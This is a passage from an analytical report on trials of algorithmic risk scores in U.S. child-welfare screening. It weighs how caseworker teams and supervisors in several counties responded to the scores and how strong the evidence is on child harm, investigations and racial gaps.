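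To test this idea, Grimon and Mills analyzed the teams' notes. They used a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether the score had been available. Given one referral with the score and one without, the prediction would correctly identify the one with the score about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The discussions therefore changed slightly.

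When the score was available, the share of notes mentioning siblings, other children or custody rose about 4 percentage points, from 59 percent. The share containing words about time, such as "prior," "new" and "immediate," also rose about 4 points, from 65 percent. Both changes are consistent with workers thinking more about the whole household and how its circumstances had changed.

The measure of time-related words is ambiguous because the word list combines references to family history with references to the present. A team that just talked more about the past would get the same result as one that compared the past with the new allegation. Meetings took about as long with the score as without it, so if the score saved time on searching, teams used that time for something else.

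The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations when the notes expressed uncertainty, and hardly at all when they did not. It also fell more in cases with discussions of 15 minutes or more, and in cases where the child had a recent hospital visit. One would expect this if the score reduced the amount of searching workers had to do. But children in these cases also suffered more harm without the score, so there was more harm to reduce.

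### Other explanations

Grimon and Mills consider several other reasons why children might have done better:

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Teams investigated more families | The investigation rate did not change |
| Teams followed the score mechanically | They did not investigate more high-scoring children |
| Workers tried harder because researchers were watching | Researchers watched both groups, and the same workers handled both |
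| Families received other services instead | The changes in services were too small to explain the result |
| The score influenced investigators | They did not normally see it, and harm also fell among uninvestigated children |

They also reject algorithm aversion, because teams did not investigate fewer high-scoring children when they saw the score. This rules out a general tendency to do the opposite of what the score suggested. Some teams may still have followed high scores while others resisted them, and those responses could cancel out in the average, as the judge's responses to the PSA did in Dane County.

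Seeing any number might have reminded teams to consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills think the score itself mattered, partly because the changes in the notes differed by score, but they cannot rule out the reminder effect. The original plan in the AEA RCT Registry could have helped to separate the two effects. It included a group of families for whom teams would see an explanation of the risk factors without a score, but the agency asked for a simpler trial.

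There is also a serious possibility that the result is due to chance, because the *p* value is just under 0.05 and the researchers designed the index after the trial. All six components of the index moved in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they overlap, so they are not six independent confirmations. The result is promising, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger trial that uses the same index.

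### What the algorithm might have achieved alone

No families in the trial had their cases decided by the algorithm, because state law sometimes requires or forbids an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead simulate a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using children from the group without scores. As in the Dane County comparison between the judge and the PSA alone, the difficulty is to estimate outcomes where the two disagree:

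| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use actual harm | Assume no extra harm without the visit |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from actual harm | Use actual harm |

The assumption in the upper right favors the algorithm, because it treats the visits the algorithm would cancel as useless. For the lower left, the researchers try a range of values for the assumed benefit, *b*. If *y* is a child's actual harm index and *m* is the lowest possible value of the index, the estimated harm is the larger of *y* − *b* and *m*.

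The teams with scores did better than this simulated algorithm unless an investigation reduced harm by at least one standard deviation, in which case the results were similar. But the difference was never statistically significant when the assumed benefit of an investigation was realistic. The claim in the paper's abstract that people working with the algorithm "would outperform" automation is therefore too strong. The simulation gives no reason to expect automation to improve results, but it doesn't show that the teams were better.

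It also assumes that every investigation has the same benefit, apart from the limit at *m*. If the algorithm chose children who benefited unusually much, it could do better than this supposed best case. The assumption is awkward because the study's main explanation is that benefits differ between children.

The other estimate concerns a smaller change that would require investigations only for the highest scores, much as Allegheny County's high-risk protocol does by default. Such a rule would help only if many of the high-scoring children whom teams did not investigate came to harm. Among uninvestigated children on referrals with a score of 20, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the score, but only about 0.1 above average when they had it.

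A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams that could not see the score, but teams that could see it seem to have found most of these children without a rule. This estimate is more trustworthy than the simulation because it uses actual outcomes in both groups and relies on fewer assumptions about the benefit of a visit. It still depends on a small group at a single score, and the difference between the two figures has a *p* value of 0.07.

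### Results by race

The sample included only 170 Black children, or 3.6 percent, and the agency had no record of race for another 29 percent. When teams did not have the score, they investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. Across the whole sample, the score seemed to reduce the racial gap by 13 points, but the margin of error was more than 20 points in either direction.

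Grimon and Mills emphasize their result for children with risk scores in the lower half. They estimate by regression that the racial gap in this group was 43 points without the score and close to zero with it, though the paper's text gives the initial gap as 60 points. Some of the groups compared contain as few as 23 Black children, so a decision about one family with several children could move a rate by more than 10 points. The change was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the researchers added race information from hospital records, or when they used the full 1 to 20 score as they had originally planned.

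The evidence on racial differences in harm is weaker still. The gap between Black children and others appeared to shrink by 62 percent, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is also consistent with a large increase. The sample included more Hispanic and low-income children than Black children, and the gaps for both groups also appeared to narrow, though neither change was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result for these groups and for girls. In 2026, Grimon and Mills explained that that result came from an error in how they had used a statistical command.

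The estimate of whom the algorithm would have investigated by itself is more reliable, because it requires no guesses about harm. Investigating the highest-scoring 30 percent would have meant significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the score.

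## Three more child-welfare agencies that tested a score

Larimer County's teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children about as often with a score as without one. Three other agencies have tested similar scores, which also run from 1 to 20 and predict whether a child will enter foster care. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, rarely changed a decision after seeing the score. Teams in an unnamed western county seem to have investigated fewer low-risk families. Supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, provided more services to the highest-risk children and placed more of them in foster care.

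### A score shown after the decision in Douglas County

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver. In 2017 it hired the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, the group led by Rhema Vaithianathan that also worked on the AFST. The researchers scored past referrals and found that staff had closed a large share of the highest-risk referrals and investigated a large share of the lowest-risk ones.

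*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the county added the score to its existing meetings. Two or three teams, each with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, met every morning to discuss the previous day's referrals. The county had to choose when in the discussion to show them the score. Seeing it first might save time, but some people feared that teams would investigate every high-scoring family without further thought. After trying both orders for four weeks, the county told teams to decide first, then look at the score and consider whether to change their decision.

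The score came with no recommendation, but managers planned to review referrals in real time when a team wanted to close them despite a high score. They also planned to look back periodically at referrals with low scores.

Having teams decide first also helps researchers, who can see whether a team changes its mind when the score appears.

The county began a year-long trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. It randomly assigned teams to meet with or without access to the score. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who had no part in building the tool, published the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). They and the sociologist Martin Eiermann then studied recordings of the meetings. Their paper, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann,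 Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), also reports that, in the trial, teams with the score were no less likely to close low-risk referrals and slightly more likely to investigate high-risk ones.

### What the teams said about the scores

The county videotaped 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams with access to the score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral, including about three minutes on the family's history and three on the initial deliberation.

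When the score matched the team's decision, workers said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning such a score.

Scores in the middle of the range didn't help, even when the team was unsure. One team couldn't decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, and looking up the score, an 8, didn't help it decide. Another worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have used those percentages to set its own threshold for investigating, but workers discussed only the score. Allegheny County's screeners also found scores from about 10 to 14 unhelpful.

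When a score contradicted the team, workers usually looked for a fault in the score. They gave three main kinds of reason:

| Objection to the score | Example |
|---|---|
| It relied too much on the past | A team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems |
| It gave some risk factors too much weight | Workers blamed a high score on a parent's drinking, although the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks |
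| It lacked context | Workers thought a score counted old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not spend the night |

Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the current allegation, so it could not reflect a new injury or a recent divorce. One team decided to investigate because a mother had physically injured her child in a fight, and a worker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's earlier records. Workers also had mistaken beliefs about the model. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

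Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts and urged the team to reconsider. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a worker said, "I don't feel comfortable." The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two.

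If half of the 207 referrals had scores, two changes would be about 2 percent of those with scores. Both changes meant doing more for a high-scoring child, which is consistent with the trial's small increase in high-risk investigations. In both cases the workers already had a reason for concern, and the score seems to have made them take it more seriously.

The researchers also checked whether teams investigated high-scoring families more often than low-scoring ones, and found no significant association. This is weaker evidence than the count of changed decisions. The sample is so small that the odds of investigation for a family with a score of 15 could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds for a family with a score of 5. An association also wouldn't have proved that the score influenced anyone, because Allegheny's staff had investigated higher-risk families more often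 even before they had a score.

Before the launch, Douglas County's staff had practiced with recent referrals, and most agreed that the scores made them think harder about a family's history. The transcripts contain little sign of this, and workers were more inclined to explain why the history no longer mattered. The study has no information on what happened to the children, so the workers may have been right. They also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have encouraged them to give reasons for disagreeing that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

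### Scores only in the morning

The western county began using its score on December 16, 2021. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. They could close a referral, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. A formal investigation can put a parent on a state registry and bar them from some jobs. The supervisor's screen showed the score with a colored label, from "very low" to "very high" risk. The county told supervisors to treat the score as extra information and attached no recommendation to it.

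For technical reasons, the software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the score's effect. They collected about 130,000 records of children named in referrals from October 2020 to September 2023. Many records did not identify the supervisor who led the meeting, so they could use only about 22,800 to estimate the effect of making the score available and 6,845 to estimate the effect of using it.

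Teams screened in 47.3 percent of children when the score was not available and 3.6 percentage points fewer when it was. The study's regressions also allow the effect to differ by risk level. With all of the researchers' adjustments, they imply these changes in the share screened in:

| Risk label | Score available | Team used the score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Low | −4.0 points | −9.1 points |
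| Medium | −2.2 points | −8.6 points |
| High | +4.8 points | −4.2 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points | −1.7 points |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and did not increase them for high-risk ones. The left column only partly supports this, because it shows a larger rise for high-risk families than fall for low-risk ones. The fall for very-low-risk families is no longer statistically significant after the adjustments. The most secure result is that the score's effect was 8.5 points higher for high-risk families than for very-low-risk families, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

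The figures in the right column match the conclusion better but are less reliable, because supervisors chose when to consult the score. They may have consulted it more often in certain kinds of cases, or the supervisors who consulted it may have been more lenient.

The evidence that the score moved low-risk families from formal investigations to informal assessments also depends on the adjustments. In the simplest comparison, teams that used the score ordered formal investigations of low-risk families about 16 points less often. After the researchers adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the type of case, the difference was about 1 point.

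The colored labels allowed a separate test of whether workers treated them as recommendations. If they did, decisions should have changed abruptly at the cutoffs between labels, but at most cutoffs they did not. The exception was the cutoff between orange "high" and red "very high," where teams screened in more families and ordered more formal investigations once the label turned red. This suggests that an alarming label can influence a decision even when the agency has attached no action to it. The evidence is tentative because the researchers tested several cutoffs, and at the one between "very low" and "low" the screening rate unexpectedly fell.

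### Whether morning and afternoon cases were comparable

The comparison works only if morning and afternoon meetings would have made similar decisions without the score, or if researchers know how they differed. After the county adopted the tool, the two sets of cases looked much alike, but the decisions did not:

| After adoption | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 11 | 11 |
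| Very low risk | 27% | 30% |
| Very high risk | 16% | 18% |
| Reported by medical staff | 15% | 18% |
| Black children | 19% | 21% |
| Screened in | 48% | 37% |
| Formal investigation | 14% | 17% |

Morning teams, which could see the score, screened in a share of children 11 percentage points higher than afternoon teams did. The main estimate goes in the opposite direction, so its comparison group must include many referrals besides those from afternoon meetings after adoption. Differences in risk level could explain at most about 5 of the 11 points. The two groups would match if about five children in every 100 changed risk category, and even if teams had made the opposite decision for all five, the gap would be only about 5 points. The rest must come from something else, such as differences in the allegations or in the people who signed up for each session, or the effect of the score itself.

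A difference-in-differences design, like the one used to study Allegheny County's racial gap, could separate these explanations by comparing how much morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. Suppose the afternoon teams' screen-in rate had always been 37 percent. The morning teams' later rate of 48 percent would be a fall of 4 points if their earlier rate had been 52 percent, but a rise of 4 points if it had been 44 percent.

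The paper's methods section describes this design, but the researchers explain in their discussion of limitations that they couldn't use it because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling which earlier referrals had gone to morning meetings. They instead adjusted for supervisors, dates and the details of each referral, which helps only if those adjustments capture whatever made mornings different. The size of the score's effect is therefore very uncertain, and even its direction for the average family is in doubt.

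The study's results on later referrals are similarly hard to use. Children whose teams used the score were 3 percentage points less likely to be referred to the hotline again within two years in one comparison, and 5 percentage points more likely in another. Neither comparison adjusts for differences between the families.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, although they do not give month-by-month figures. Supervisors used the score more over the same period, so the effects did not fade because they stopped looking at it. The researchers suggest that workers may have absorbed the score's lessons or learned to disregard it. Workers who had absorbed the lessons would have applied them in the afternoon too, moving afternoon decisions toward the morning ones. If they had learned to disregard the score, morning decisions would have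 returned to their earlier pattern. The researchers also mention that the model may have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic.

To prevent such fading, they propose that agencies consider investigating by default every family labeled high or very high risk, with a written reason required for any override. Allegheny County's high-risk protocol already works this way. The proposal would focus mainly on the families for whom they concluded that the score changed nothing, so the western county's results are of little help in predicting what such a default would do.

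### A score for supervisors in Northampton County

Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania, receives about 8,000 calls a year to its child-abuse hotline. It hired Vaithianathan's center in 2021 and planned to use the score in screening decisions, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021).

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a 2026 working paper by the economists Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, reports a randomized trial of the score covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For some referrals, supervisors received the score in addition to the usual case records. When they had the score, they provided more services to the children at highest predicted risk and placed more of them in foster care. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment referrals fell,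 and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened in the supervisors' decisions or the children's later outcomes.

The Northampton supervisors had a different job from the hotline teams in Colorado. A hotline team decides whether the agency should visit a family at all, and a long history is not enough to justify a visit. The supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a family's history is a good reason to read a file more carefully or ask a caseworker more questions, even if the latest report is fairly mild.

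*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, an undated local news report from LehighValleyNews.com, describes one way the county used the tool. The screener who first assessed a report did not see the score. If the screener wanted to close the report, a supervisor had to approve, and the supervisor ran the file through the tool. If the score was from 1 to 8, the supervisor could close the report without reading the file. This was a strong default, because nobody would look at the case again. At the time, about 1 percent of children in the lowest risk group entered foster care within a year, compared with 38 percent in the highest.

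Such a rule gives supervisors more time for other cases. A supervisor with ten hours to review 40 files has 15 minutes for each. If 16 score 8 or below and the supervisor skips them, the other 24 can have 25 minutes each. But one of the 16 may contain a serious new allegation that the screener misjudged. The trial may have used a different procedure, so its results can't show whether skipping such files is safe.

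An increase in foster care isn't a benefit in itself, and a supervisor who trusts a high score may help make its prediction come true. The fall in later referrals is more encouraging, because most referrals come from people outside the agency. But it could partly result from the placements, since a child who has left home is no longer exposed to the reported parents. Services would tend to increase referrals, though, because families who receive them meet more professionals who must report abuse. Hospital records, which the Larimer County trial used, would show more clearly whether children suffered less harm.

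The increase in placements must have been fairly large for a trial of this size to detect it, unless placements were unusually common in the county. Larimer County's trial had almost as many children but could not have detected even a fairly large change in removals, because only about 3 percent of investigated children there entered foster care within 90 days, according to Grimon and Mills. Small trials that find an effect on a rare outcome tend to overestimate it, so another county should not expect a change of the same size.

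### Why different decisions changed

The three agencies gave people similar numbers at different points in their work:

| Agency | Decision | When staff saw the score | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Team chose whether to investigate | After reaching a provisional decision | Slightly more high-risk investigations |
| Western county | Team closed the referral or chose an informal or formal response | During morning meetings | Fewer low-risk referrals screened in |
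| Northampton County | Supervisor chose which cases needed closer scrutiny | Alongside the case records | More services and placements at the highest risk |

A hotline team may find a low score easier to act on than a high one. In the western county, teams without the score screened in about 46 percent of very-low-risk children but only 34 percent of very-high-risk ones. Part of the gap arose because high-scoring families differed in other ways, such as already having an open case, but about 7 points remained after adjustments. The teams could usually see the history behind a high score, and they had often decided that another visit would add little. A low score could be more useful. For example, if a caller sounded alarmed but gave few facts, a record with nothing worrying in it might reassure the team somewhat.

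This explanation resembles Grimon and Mills's idea that teams consider how much good a visit would do, as well as how much danger the child is in. It doesn't fit Douglas County, where teams could also see the family's history, but the small change was among high-risk families. The managers' reviews could account for the difference. A team that closed a high-scoring referral might have to defend its decision, and in one recorded meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would overrule them "because of the score." A team that investigated a low-scoring family could expect only a periodic check afterward, which probably put less pressure on the team.

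In the arrangement that the news report describes, Northampton County supervisors ran the score only on reports that screeners wanted to close, so it could add investigations but not cancel any. The lowest-scoring reports would stay closed, as the screeners intended, and any changes would almost inevitably be in high-risk cases. If the trial instead used the score later, during investigations, the changes were probably in high-risk cases because supervisors had more ways to respond to a high score, including services that a hotline team does not control.

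The contrast between the counties may also be smaller than it appears in the summaries. The western county's estimates include a possible increase for high-risk families, and its study design is the weakest of the three. Douglas County's change was slight. Each result also comes from dividing a sample by risk level, which leaves fewer cases in each group and makes chance differences more likely. The counties also differed in population, budget and staff. A trial within one county could test whether people's jobs explain the contrast by giving the same score to hotline teams for some families and only to supervisors for others.
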